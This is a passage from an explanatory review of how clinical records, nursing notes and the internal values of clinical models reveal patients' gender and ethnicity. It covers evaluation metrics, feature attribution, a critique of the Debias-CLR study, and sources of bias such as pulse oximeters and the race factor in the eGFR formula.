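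Balanced accuracy makes such results easier to compare. *Machine Learning Model as a Useful Tool for Prediction of Thyroid Nodules* defines it as the share of each class that the model identifies correctly, averaged over the classes. In the earlier example of 100 Black and 900 White patients, a classifier that correctly identifies 60 of the Black patients and 810 of the White patients is 87 percent accurate, while predicting White for everyone is 90 percent accurate. But the classifier's balanced accuracy is 75 percent, the average of 60 and 90 percent, while predicting White for everyone scores only 50 percent. Balanced accuracy depends on the cut-off between the two predictions, so it is best to also report the AUC, which does not require a cut-off.

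The base rate is too low a bar when the classifier reads a clinical model's internal values instead of the record. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) points out that if gender is associated with the outcome, a classifier can predict gender fairly well just by learning the outcome. He and colleagues calculate how well. For two groups and an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the AUC from the outcome alone is

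AUC = ½ + |d| / 2

where d is the difference between the groups' outcome rates. If 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men are readmitted, knowing who was readmitted gives an AUC of 0.6 for gender. To find out whether the internal values reveal more than this, the researcher can calculate the AUC separately for patients who were readmitted and patients who weren't.

Each score also needs a confidence interval. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict recorded race from the internal values of a language model that was summarising hospital notes. They split the data by patient and tested on 500 notes from each of five groups, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. To get the intervals, they drew patients at random from the test data, with repeats, and recalculated the accuracy, doing this 10,000 times (a bootstrap). They drew patients instead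 of single notes because notes about the same person are not independent. One version of the model gave an accuracy of 23.0 percent with a 95 percent interval from 21.4 to 24.7, which is slightly but clearly better than guessing. Another gave 20.3 percent with an interval from 18.8 to 21.9, which is consistent with guessing.

Finally, the researcher should repeat the test at another hospital. *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning* did this for models that diagnose COVID-19, using emergency admissions to four English hospital groups. An attribute classifier can be tested at a second hospital in two ways. Applying the original classifier to the second hospital's records shows whether the same clues work there. It may fail because it learned a local pattern, such as which ward takes women, even though the new records reveal gender in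 other ways. Training a new classifier on those records shows how much they reveal. A developer who wants to use a clinical model at the second hospital needs to train the new classifier.

### Tracing the result to particular features

A high AUC shows that the attribute is predictable but not which features are responsible. There are three common ways to find out.

Permutation importance is the quickest way to measure how much the classifier relies on a feature. The researcher shuffles that feature's values among the test patients and measures how far the AUC falls, without retraining the classifier. A slower method is to delete the feature, train a new classifier and compare the two AUCs. This shows whether gender or ethnicity would still be predictable without that feature.

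SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) values divide the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction among the patient's features. The calculation starts from the average prediction and adds the features one at a time. The change from adding a feature depends on which features were added before it, so its SHAP value is the average change over all possible orders, or an approximation of that average. SHAP values are useful for rare codes, which barely affect measures averaged over all patients. In the invented dataset of 500 women and 500 men, deleting the pregnancy code would lower the AUC by at most about 0.02, but the code would have a large SHAP value for each of the 20 women who have it.

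Correlated features make all three methods harder to interpret. Suppose the classifier's only features are haemoglobin and haematocrit, which are low in exactly the same patients of that dataset, and its AUC is 0.65. The table shows how far each procedure would lower the AUC.

| Procedure | Haemoglobin | Haematocrit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle, if the classifier weights both equally | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
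| Shuffle, if the classifier uses only haemoglobin | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Delete and retrain | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

When a record includes both haemoglobin and haematocrit, deleting one feature at a time makes both look harmless, because each can replace the other. The result of shuffling depends on which of the two the classifier used, and that may change from one training run to the next. Shuffling one of them also creates patients with low haemoglobin and normal haematocrit, a combination the classifier has never seen. SHAP values would split the credit evenly if the classifier weighted both equally. If it used only haemoglobin, some versions of SHAP would give haemoglobin all the credit, and others would still give half to haematocrit.

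Features that are informative only in combination cause the opposite problem. In the hospital that swaps its wards in July, the ward and the date together give an AUC of 1. Deleting either lowers it to 0.5, so each seems to account for the entire improvement over chance.

The practical solution is to delete related features as a group, such as all the blood counts or all the nursing notes. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* weakens the proxies in its datasets by repeatedly removing the strongest predictor of the protected attribute. Tracking the AUC after each deletion also helps show how concentrated the information is. If the AUC drops to 0.5 after three deletions, there are a few strong proxies, but if it declines slowly over hundreds, the information is spread across many features and removing individual ones will not achieve much.

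### Debias-CLR as a case study

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the other features together predicted gender or ethnicity before trying to remove both from the data. Their records covered 2,429 stays by 1,200 heart failure patients at a Chicago hospital between 2016 and 2021. The record of each stay contained a list of diagnoses, the conclusions of procedure reports and repeated measurements of six vital signs, such as pulse and temperature.

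Agarwal and colleagues converted the diagnoses, reports and vital signs into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to summarise its input. ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on hospital notes, turned the diagnoses into 768 numbers and the reports into another 768. A second kind of network turned each vital sign into 100 numbers, which brought the total to 2,136 features per stay. They ranked these features by mutual information with gender, kept the top half and trained five classifiers to predict gender. They did the same for ethnicity, which they recorded as Hispanic or non-Hispanic. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

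| Classifier | Gender, all features | Gender, top half | Ethnicity, all features | Ethnicity, top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 54.6 | 59.1 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Logistic regression | 65.0 | 70.2 | 76.7 | 79.2 |
| Support vector machine | 59.1 | 60.9 | 72.5 | 69.8 |
| Neural network | 56.6 | 60.7 | 83.2 | 85.4 |
| Random forest | 62.5 | 60.3 | 84.1 | 86.3 |

With feature selection, the best accuracy rose from 65.0 to 70.2 percent for gender and from 84.1 to 86.3 percent for ethnicity. Accuracy fell in two of the ten comparisons, by 2.2 points for the random forest predicting gender and by 2.7 points for the support vector machine predicting ethnicity. Agarwal and colleagues write that selecting features improved accuracy and take this as a sign of a relationship between the features and the protected attributes.

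The improvement from using only the top half of the features is also weak evidence of a relationship, because the top half cannot contain more information than the full set. A classifier can do better with fewer features because there are fewer irrelevant ones to overfit. Comparing accuracy with the base rate gives better evidence. Women accounted for 52 percent of the stays, so 70.2 percent is 18 points better than always guessing "woman". Non-Hispanic patients accounted for 79 percent of the stays, so the best classifier for ethnicity is only 7 points better than always guessing "non-Hispanic".

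However, 79 percent may not be the right figure to compare with. Agarwal and colleagues describe balancing both attributes with SMOTE, selecting features, and then splitting the data 80:20. They do not say that they limited the first two steps to the training data. If they worked in that order, the test data was half Hispanic and the base rate was 50 percent. But 1,409 of the 1,919 Hispanic records would then have been artificial, many of them blends of training and test records, which could have raised the accuracy for ethnicity considerably. Gender was already nearly balanced and needed only 109 artificial records, so SMOTE can have had little effect there. Agarwal and colleagues conclude from the higher accuracy that the features are more closely related to ethnicity than to gender, but the difference may come from the base rate or from SMOTE.

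Selecting features before the split could also explain part of the improvement. The dataset had about 1.1 stays per feature. In Demircioğlu's 2021 experiment, selecting features too early raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.07 in the three datasets with the most similar ratios. Those figures are not directly comparable, because Demircioğlu kept at most 32 features while Agarwal and colleagues kept 1,068, and keeping more features reduces the influence of chance. Still, the improvement in predicting ethnicity was only 2.2 points, so even a smaller effect could matter.

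Agarwal and colleagues also don't say whether they split the data by patient. The patients had two stays each on average. If everyone had exactly two, a random 80:20 split of the stays would leave about 80 percent of the test stays with the same patient's other stay in the training data. Some of the success in predicting gender could then come from identifying patients who also appear in the training data.

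The results have no confidence intervals. The test set is 20 percent of 2,429 stays, or about 486, so the margin of error is about 4 points either way for gender and 3 points for ethnicity, or more if several stays belong to the same patient. An improvement of 2.2 points corresponds to about 11 stays. The embeddings probably reveal something about gender, but the size of the effect is uncertain. For ethnicity, whether there is any effect at all depends on how the researchers prepared the test data.

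The test also cannot show which clinical facts act as proxies. A number in a ClinicalBERT embedding does not stand for a particular diagnosis, and one diagnosis affects many numbers, so a clinician cannot review the 1,068 selected features by name. Agarwal and colleagues could have learned more by retraining without the diagnoses, the reports or the vital signs, or by deleting single diagnoses from the text before computing the embeddings.

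### The debiasing step and its results

To remove the information, Agarwal and colleagues used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for some pairs of records and different outputs for others. For each woman's stay they made a counterpart by replacing the 1,068 selected features with the average values for men. The other 1,068 stayed the same. Men's stays got the average values for women, and a second network did the same for ethnicity. The training minimises

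−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the network's outputs for a stay and its counterpart, sim is a measure of similarity, τ is a constant and the sum runs over all the other records in the batch. The loss is small when a stay is much more similar to its counterpart than to anything else. The outputs of the trained network are the debiased embeddings.

This method removes more than gender, because all women's counterparts have the same 1,068 values and the network has to disregard most individual differences in those features, including medically relevant ones. It can also leave in some information about gender, because a stay and its counterpart have the same values for the lower-ranked features, which are less informative individually but may still reveal gender together.

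Agarwal and colleagues measured success with SC-WEAT, an association score adapted from research on bias in word embeddings. They calculated how similar each group's embeddings were to 12 disease themes, such as chronic heart disease, taken from earlier work. The score is the difference between the groups' average similarities divided by the standard deviation. It ranges from −2 to 2, and 0 means no difference.

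| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, themes in diagnoses | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Gender, themes in procedure reports | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ethnicity, themes in diagnoses | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Ethnicity, themes in procedure reports | −1.0 | 0.3 |

These results come from training on 80 percent of the data. With 20 percent, debiasing increased the association with diagnoses from 1.2 to 1.4 for gender and from 1.0 to 1.4 for ethnicity. The scores before debiasing are also unstable. For ethnicity and procedure reports, they were −0.4, 0.6, 1.0 and −1.0 as the share of training data rose from 20 to 80 percent. Agarwal and colleagues link the −1.0 to earlier findings that Hispanic patients receive fewer procedures, but the association was equally strong in the opposite direction with slightly less training data.

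The published algorithm compares embeddings of 2,136 numbers with theme vectors of 12 numbers. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is defined only for vectors of equal length. Agarwal and colleagues also do not explain how they matched the embeddings to the theme vectors.

They also checked whether the debiased embeddings could still predict patient stays of more than a week. Logistic regression's accuracy rose from 74.3 to 76.5 percent after debiasing for gender and from 81.7 to 84.2 percent after debiasing for ethnicity, while random forests became 2 to 3 points less accurate. But the two logistic regression figures from before debiasing should be about equal, since both describe predictions of the same outcome from the original embeddings, and they differ by 7.4 points, about three times the improvement from debiasing.

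Agarwal and colleagues did not retrain the gender and ethnicity classifiers on the debiased embeddings, so it is unknown whether the attributes became harder to predict. The association scores cannot show this, because they compare group averages, and groups with equal averages can still be easy to tell apart. Liu and colleagues did retest after debiasing their language model, and found that race was no longer predictable from the internal values at the last word of the input, which they had targeted. But when they averaged the values over the whole input, a linear classifier still identified the recorded group about 32 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

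## How accurately do clinical records reveal gender and ethnicity?

Agarwal and colleagues had only 2,429 hospital stays, too few to measure precisely how much their records revealed. Other researchers have trained attribute classifiers on much larger datasets, the largest with more than five million patients, and predicted gender and ethnicity clearly better than guessing. Their results are hard to compare because the studies used different parts of the record, grouped patients differently and measured success differently.

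### Measurements from intensive care

Intensive care units measure their patients far more often than other wards do, so their records contain long series of values. Liao and Voldman (2023), in *Learning and DiSentangling Patient Static Information from Time-series Electronic HEalth Record (STEER)*, used 38,766 adult stays from MIMIC-IV, each lasting between one and ten days. They trained neural networks on the values recorded over time, without demographics or a list of the patient's chronic diseases. The AUC was 0.857 for gender, which they call biological sex, and 0.833 for race. (Velichkovska and colleagues had already predicted race from vital signs in 2022.)

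The figure of 0.833 for race covers only Black and White patients, so it does not measure how easily a classifier could identify Asian or Hispanic patients. Liao and Voldman left out the other groups because they were small. Hispanic patients, for example, accounted for 3.4 percent of the stays. The test for race excluded almost a quarter of the stays in total, and most of the excluded stays had a race recorded as other or unknown.

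The figure for gender would probably be higher with complete records. A pregnancy or a prostate operation identifies a patient's gender almost with certainty, but the classifier had no diagnosis or procedure codes and relied on measurements.

### The internal values of clinical models

Liao and Voldman also tested whether models trained for other purposes encode gender and race. They trained three types of neural network on each of three tasks: predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a stay, predicting a patient's SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, a measure of organ failure from 0 to 24) a day ahead, and predicting that score for patients with sepsis only. None of the nine models received gender or race as an input. Liao and Voldman then trained small classifiers to predict gender and race from each model's internal values.

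They repeated the test on eICU, a database of intensive care stays at other US hospitals. The table lists the AUCs, with the range across the nine models where available.

| Data | Gender | Race (Black or White) |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements, Boston | 0.857 | 0.833 |
| Internal values, Boston | 0.823–0.851 | 0.767–0.810 |
| Internal values, eICU hospitals | 0.654–0.729 | 0.709–0.767 |

A model computes its internal values from the measurements, so those values cannot contain more information about gender than the measurements do. They could contain much less, since predicting death does not obviously require distinguishing women from men. The link between gender and death does not explain the result, because even if all 3,552 patients who died in hospital had been women, knowing who died would give an AUC of only 0.61 for gender.

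Liao and Voldman applied the Boston models and classifiers to data from the eICU hospitals without retraining them. The AUC fell by 0.11 to 0.17 for gender but only by 0.04 to 0.07 for race, so race became easier to predict than gender for all nine models. This is surprising because physical differences between women and men should vary little between hospitals. The gender classifiers may have relied on something specific to the Boston data, but Liao and Voldman did not investigate which measurements were responsible.

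Models may be able to predict more from the eICU records than these figures show. When Liao and Voldman trained on eICU data instead, the AUCs on new eICU stays ranged from 0.697 to 0.878 across gender, race, age and various diseases.

Liao and Voldman's other evidence is weaker. They gave one of the SOFA models 18 additional facts about each patient, including gender, race and age, and its typical error stayed at about 1.7 points. They conclude that the measurements already contained this information, but the model would also have failed to improve if the additional facts were irrelevant to the outcome. For that reason, Cheng and colleagues rejected a definition of redundant encoding based on this kind of comparison. Predicting the attribute directly, as Liao and Voldman did in their first analysis, avoids the problem.

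Thakur, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Data encoding for healthcare data democratization and information leakage prevention*, obtained similar results with five types of neural network. Their models predicted death for 21,156 stays from MIMIC-III, an earlier edition of the Boston dataset, and for 8,000 stays from a public competition. Other models predicted acute respiratory failure for 122,588 eICU stays. Thakur and colleagues could predict gender from the internal values of all these models. They could also predict from the eICU models whether a patient was Asian, African-American, Hispanic or Caucasian.

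Their attribute classifier was a single linear layer that took as input the last internal values before the clinical model's output. The clinical model computes its output from the same values, so information about gender was available when it made its prediction. A model could therefore easily use gender, though this does not prove that any of them did.

Clinical models seem to retain a broad description of the patient, including gender and ethnicity. Thakur and colleagues also predicted 25 acute and chronic disorders from the mortality models, with an average AUC of about 0.7, and some of these disorders had little connection with death. Liao and Voldman predicted severe liver disease from internal model values with an AUC of at least 0.916, which is higher than for gender or race.

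### Nursing notes

Adam and colleagues predicted self-reported race from 4.2 million nursing notes about 57,839 patients in Boston and New York. The notes contained no explicit mentions of race. The study included only Black and White patients and only each patient's first stay. The best model used word counts and combined logistic regression with a set of decision trees. It achieved AUCs of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York.

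Differences in how often Black and White patients have certain diseases account for only part of this. Among patients with diabetes, the AUC was still 0.80 in Boston and 0.76 in New York, and it was above 0.7 in every other subgroup tested.

Some of the words that remained were strong clues, such as "Baptist", "Russian" and "kosher". But when Adam and colleagues removed the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes, the AUC fell only from 0.83 to 0.73. The notes still contained many weaker clues, so deleting a short list of words would not stop a model from predicting race better than chance.

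How researchers group patients may also greatly affect accuracy. In 2018, Boag and colleagues predicted race from the Boston notes with an AUC of only 0.62. They had separated White patients from everyone else, and Adam and colleagues argue that merging all minorities into one group severely limited the model's accuracy. The two teams also used different methods, so the grouping may not explain the whole difference between their results. Boag and colleagues found gender easy to predict from the same notes.

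The comparison with physicians favours the models less than it first appears. Adam and colleagues showed 42 physicians ten redacted notes, half of them about Black patients. They had deliberately chosen four notes that their model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two for which its prediction was uncertain. The physicians were right 54 percent of the time and described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses. The model was therefore no better than the physicians on these ten notes. The model with the AUC of 0.83 also had the advantage of using all of a patient's notes together, while the physicians judged single notes.

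Even so, the survey suggests that a clinician who reviews a model's inputs for proxies could miss them.

A simulation by Adam and colleagues indicates how much bias a model can reproduce when race can be predicted only imperfectly from the notes. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients from the Boston data and randomly gave half of them an imaginary condition. Among those with the condition, they assigned treatment more often to White patients. They then trained a model to recommend treatment from the condition and the redacted notes. The model's recommendation rates differed by 3 percentage points when the treatment rates differed by 10, and by almost 10 points when the treatment rates differed by 30. The model therefore reproduced about a third of the disparity, and Adam and colleagues suggest that it didn't reproduce the rest because it couldn't identify race perfectly.

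### Newer language models

The AUCs of 0.83 and 0.78 are best understood as minimums, because language models have become much better at interpreting text since 2022. Adam and colleagues' best model ignored word order, and the language model they tried could read only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that the American rules for removing identities from medical records are out of date, because they cover explicit identifiers such as names but ignore what correlations in the rest of the text reveal. According to Censinet, a company that sells risk-management software to hospitals, they analysed 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients and used AI models to predict six attributes, including sex, neighbourhood and type of insurance. Censinet does not name ethnicity as one of the six, but neighbourhood and insurance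 are both associated with it in the United States.

Liu and colleagues reported an accuracy of about 32 percent for race, but they used a language model they had already debiased and covered five groups instead of two, so their result does not replace Adam and colleagues' figures. Boag and colleagues' older result of 0.62 no longer seems a useful guide, since Adam and colleagues did much better on notes from the same hospital with fairly simple methods.

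### Diagnoses

In RIDDLE, Kim and colleagues predicted ethnicity from the disease histories of 1.65 million patients in New York and Chicago. The classifier's roughly 15,000 features were age, gender and codes for diagnoses, procedures and other medical events. It assigned each patient to one of four groups and was right 66.8 percent of the time.

The largest group was "Other", with 53.2 percent of the patients, followed by White, Hispanic and Black patients. The classifier was 13.6 percentage points more accurate than always guessing "Other". Kim and colleagues also calculated an average AUC of 0.833 for distinguishing each group from the other three.

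Logistic regression, a much simpler method, was right 64.4 percent of the time, so most of the improvement did not require a neural network. When Kim and colleagues deleted 30 percent of all entries at random, the neural network's accuracy fell only to 64.3 percent, presumably because the remaining entries contained much of the same information.

Seven of the ten most predictive codes recorded an examination, screening or counselling rather than an illness or symptom. But Kim and colleagues added up each code's contribution over all patients, so their ranking favours common codes. Sickle cell disease strongly predicted Black or Hispanic ethnicity in their model, but it is too rare to rank near the top.

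### Adding the record to names and addresses

Cheng and colleagues investigated how much a clinical record adds to what a patient's name and address already reveal about ethnicity. Both are strong clues in the United States. According to the study's census figures, 93 percent of people named Lopez are Hispanic, while 71 percent of people named Smith are White and 23 percent are Black. The researchers trained a classifier on such percentages for the patients' names and neighbourhoods. They then added the rest of the record in stages, starting with age, gender, marital status and state of residence, and ending with diagnoses and procedures.

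Their dataset offered a good chance of predicting race from the records. It covered 5.2 million patients from all 50 states, and the researchers selected the diagnosis codes partly for their mutual information with race. But it did not include clinical notes or laboratory results.

Cheng and colleagues focus on the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, because the AUC can be misleadingly high when a group is small. Recall is the share of a group's members that the classifier finds. Precision is the share of patients it assigns to the group who actually belong to it. One way to calculate the AUPRC is to go down the list of patients from highest score to lowest, record the precision at each member of the group, and average the results.

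The invented example used earlier for the AUC had two Black patients with scores of 0.8 and 0.4 and three White patients with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The precision is 1 at the first Black patient and 2/3 at the second, so the AUPRC is their average, 0.83, the same as the AUC. If there were ten White patients at each of the three scores instead of one, the AUC would still be 0.83, because the Black patient would still have the higher score in five out of every six pairs. But ten White patients would rank above the second Black patient, so the precision there would be 2/12 and the AUPRC would fall to 0.58. Random guessing gives an AUPRC close to the group's base rate.

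Adding all the other features to names and addresses raised the micro AUPRC, which counts every patient equally, from 0.933 to 0.944. It raised the macro AUPRC, which counts every group equally, from 0.585 to 0.621. Accuracy rose from 88.1 to 89.2 percent, compared with 75.5 percent for always guessing "White".

The following table shows the results by group for the classifier with all the features.

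| Group | Base rate | AUC | AUPRC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 75.5% | 0.930 | 0.970 | 96.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.6% | 0.962 | 0.891 | 83.4% |
| Black | 9.0% | 0.931 | 0.681 | 44.2% |
| Asian | 2.2% | 0.964 | 0.806 | 72.9% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 0.5% | 0.839 | 0.198 | 7.3% |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 0.2% | 0.817 | 0.182 | 7.4% |

The AUC is almost the same for Black and White patients, but the classifier identified 97 percent of White patients and 44 percent of Black patients. In a group of 100,000 patients with the same composition, 9,000 would be Black. The classifier would identify about 3,980 of them, miss about 5,020, and wrongly label about 1,070 other patients as Black.

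Clinical records contain some information about even the smallest groups, although the scores for these groups are low. The AUPRC for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders is 0.182, almost 80 times their base rate. The additional features also improved predictions for American Indian and Alaska Native patients more than the overall averages suggest, raising recall from 3.7 to 7.3 percent.

The macro average also depends on how researchers define the groups. When Cheng and colleagues combined Asian patients with Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, the macro AUPRC for names and addresses alone was 0.666. Separating the two groups lowered the score to 0.585 with the same patients and features.

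### Why a high AUC is compatible with little added information

The AUCs above 0.8 are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that medical data add little information about race, because the record can contain plenty of information that names and addresses already provide. For example, a Spanish surname and a recorded preference for Spanish are both clues that a patient is Hispanic.

Cheng and colleagues tested this by training classifiers without names and addresses. Performance improved with each set of features and approached, but never reached, that of classifiers using only names and addresses. The rest of the record therefore contained considerable information about race, though much uncertainty remained. This second test is more relevant to proxies because developers rarely give a clinical model names and street addresses.

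A classifier with an AUC above 0.8 can also mislabel many individual patients. In Liao and Voldman's test for race, about 11 percent of the stays belonged to Black patients, and the AUC was 0.833. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that identifies half of the Black patients would also select about 9 percent of the White patients. Out of 1,000 patients, the classifier would select 57 Black and 76 White patients, so most of those it labelled Black would be White. If half of the patients were Black, the AUC would still be 0.833, but about 85 percent of the patients selected would be Black.

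### Which figures can be compared

Three of these studies report an AUC of about 0.83 for race. Two of them, one by Liao and Voldman and the other by Adam and colleagues, distinguished Black from White patients at the same Boston hospital. Their results suggest that measurements and nursing notes reveal race about equally well there, although the two datasets cover different sets of patients. The third, by Kim and colleagues, reports an average of 0.833 over four groups, the largest of which is "Other", so its similarity to the other two figures is a coincidence.

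Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies because the patients and groups stay the same. The table lists the main results and the figures each can reasonably be compared with.

| Source | Prediction | Data | Result | Comparable figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and Voldman | Gender | Measurements, Boston | AUC 0.857 | 0.823–0.851 from internal values |
| Liao and Voldman | Black or White | Measurements, Boston | AUC 0.833 | 0.767–0.810 from internal values; 0.83 from nursing notes |
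| Adam and colleagues | Black or White | Nursing notes, Boston | AUC 0.83 | 0.78 in New York; 0.833 from measurements |
| Kim and colleagues | Four groups | Diagnoses, age and gender | Accuracy 66.8% | 53.2% for always guessing "Other" |
| Cheng and colleagues | Six groups | Names, addresses and record | Macro AUPRC 0.621 | 0.585 from names and addresses alone |
| Liu and colleagues | Five groups | Internal values of a debiased language model | Accuracy about 32% | 20% for guessing |

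## Where in the record does the information come from?

Information about gender and ethnicity in a clinical record can come from five sources: differences between bodies, measuring devices that work better on some patients than on others, formulas that take gender or ethnicity as an input, clinicians' decisions, and the social conditions in which patients live. Not all of these involve unfairness. In their review of the evidence on bias in health records, Perets and colleagues included 116 studies and excluded 45 others that showed differences between groups but no evidence of bias.

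### Differences between bodies

Physical clues to gender include sex-specific conditions and measurements such as haemoglobin, creatinine and height. Some of these measurements can change while the gender field stays the same. *Effects of gender affirming hormone therapy with testosterone on renal function*, a meta-analysis, reports that after a year on testosterone, people assigned female at birth had estimated kidney function about 17 points lower when calculated with the formula for women. Laboratories base this estimate on creatinine, and the early decline probably reflects a change in how much creatinine the body produces, not kidney damage. A classifier that relies on creatinine could therefore predict "man" for a patient still recorded as "female".

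There are fewer bodily clues to ethnicity than to gender. Two are sickle cell disease and skin colour. Skin colour can also enter the record indirectly, by affecting a measuring device's readings.

### Measuring devices

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a finger, where skin pigment and blood both absorb some of it. Blood with oxygen absorbs the two kinds of light in different proportions from blood without it, so the device can estimate oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin that carries oxygen.

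In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) compared five models of fingertip oximeter with laboratory analysis of arterial blood in 903 intensive care patients in England. They measured skin tone with a handheld instrument instead of inferring it from ethnicity. On average, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for darker skin than for lighter skin, depending on the oximeter.

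This small difference had a large effect on how often the devices missed low oxygen. When a patient's true saturation was 92 percent or lower, the devices showed more than 94 percent in 1.2 to 26.9 percent of cases for lighter skin and in 7.6 to 62.2 percent for darker skin. England's National Health Service had supplied these models to COVID-19 patients for use at home. Martin and colleagues did not test the hospital monitors attached to the same patients, so the error in ordinary intensive care records may be larger or smaller.

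There is experimental evidence that pigment itself causes the error. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that pigmented skin in pigs makes the red-light signal less sensitive to changes in oxygen. The error also seems avoidable. In the pilot study *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a prototype that used lasers instead of light-emitting diodes gave almost the same readings for dark and light skin.

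### Separating the sources in vital signs

Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, investigated how much of the information about race in vital signs comes from the devices. They used eICU, which contains 200,859 intensive care admissions to 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They selected adults with at least two readings each of heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, which left 10,763 stays. Of these, 85 percent were for White patients, 10 percent for Black patients and 5 percent for Hispanic patients.

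The patients had two kinds of blood pressure and oxygen readings, one from an arm cuff and a pulse oximeter and the other from an arterial line, a thin tube in an artery. The researchers could therefore swap readings from one device for those from another while keeping the patients the same.

They matched 844 Black patients with 844 White patients on age (within five years), gender, admission diagnosis and APACHE IV, a severity-of-illness score. Without matching, a classifier might succeed only because the White patients were older or had different diseases. The best-known version of their classifier, XGBoost, builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. After tuning, it distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.74. The AUC was also 0.74 for Hispanic and Black patients, with only 222 patients per group, and 0.67 for Hispanic and White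 patients, with only 392 per group.

The table shows the tuned classifier's results for Black and White patients with different features.

| Features | AUC |
|---|---|
| All four vital signs | 0.74 |
| Pulse-oximeter readings, heart rate, breathing rate | 0.72 |
| Arterial oxygen readings, heart rate, breathing rate | 0.60 |
| Cuff blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate | 0.64 |
| Arterial blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate | 0.63 |
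| Invasive measurements only | 0.64 |
| How often staff took measurements | 0.57 |

Replacing the pulse-oximeter readings with arterial ones lowered the AUC from 0.72 to 0.60, so much of the information appears to come from the device. Replacing the cuff readings made almost no difference, although cuffs can be inaccurate on large arms. Pulse oximetry also ranked as the most influential measurement by SHAP value.

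The medians fit this explanation. The median pulse oximeter reading was 99 percent for Black patients and 98 percent for White patients, while the median arterial readings were 97.6 and 97.4 percent. One point is small compared with the variation between single readings, but the classifier received summaries of a whole day, such as the mean and the minimum, which make a consistent shift easier to detect.

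Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.73 with the pulse-oximeter features, so a weighted sum of them was enough to use the information they contain. With all the vital signs, its AUC was only 0.61. The full set included the pulse-oximeter readings, so the lower AUC probably comes from a training problem, such as overfitting, rather than a lack of information.

How often staff took measurements was a weak predictor of patients' race. Velichkovska and colleagues suggest this may be because intensive care staff check vital signs routinely. Their result does not rule out larger racial differences in how often patients get tests that a doctor has to order.

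### What the matching leaves open

The invasive measurements alone still gave an AUC of 0.64, which pulse oximeters and arm cuffs can't explain. A physical difference between the groups is only one possible explanation, and Velichkovska and colleagues note that studies have found more genetic variation within races than between them.

The groups still differed after matching. The median age was 59 for Black patients and 63 for White patients, and 457 of the Black patients and 483 of the White patients were men. The age difference does not seem to explain the result. When the researchers required matched patients to be exactly the same age, the AUC was 0.78 for the remaining 1,064 patients.

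The severity score is a more serious problem. If APACHE IV underestimates how ill one group is, patients from different groups with equal scores are not equally ill, and their vital signs will differ for that reason. The matching variables also don't include the hospital. Hospitals differ in their share of Black patients, their equipment and their routines for recording measurements, so a classifier might partly be detecting which hospital treated the patient.

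Every patient in the study needed an arterial line to have a complete set of readings, and clinicians decide who gets one. If they inserted lines in White patients with mildly unstable blood pressure but in Black patients only when it was very unstable, blood pressure would differ between the two groups in the study even if it did not differ among intensive care patients in general. Velichkovska and colleagues mention this kind of selection as a possible explanation, but their data cannot confirm it.

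The result may also not hold for every kind of patient. The AUC was 0.71 for patients with sepsis, 0.60 for those with high blood pressure, and 0.50 for those with heart failure, which is no better than guessing. Velichkovska and colleagues treat only heart failure as an exception, but the figure for high blood pressure is also well below 0.74. These subgroup estimates are imprecise.

### Formulas that contain the attribute

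Kidney function is the clearest example of a formula that puts race into a laboratory result. Laboratories estimate the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. In the United States, the most common formula before 2021 was one that the research group CKD-EPI published in 2009. NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, a page by the US government's kidney research institute, gives it as

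eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if African American]

where Scr is creatinine in mg/dL. The constant κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. The minimum and maximum serve to apply a gentler slope to low creatinine values than to high ones.

The last factor raised the estimate by 15.9 percent for Black patients. According to the American Kidney Fund's *eGFR Test Change*, the factor came from research that found higher creatinine levels in people who identified as Black, which researchers attributed to differences in muscle.

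The 2021 replacement has no factor for race. National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)* gives it as

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

with the same κ, and with α equal to −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men.

The following table applies both formulas to a 65-year-old with a creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL.

| Recorded sex | 2009, not Black | 2009, Black | 2021 |
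|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 57 | 66 | 61 |
| Female | 43 | 50 | 46 |

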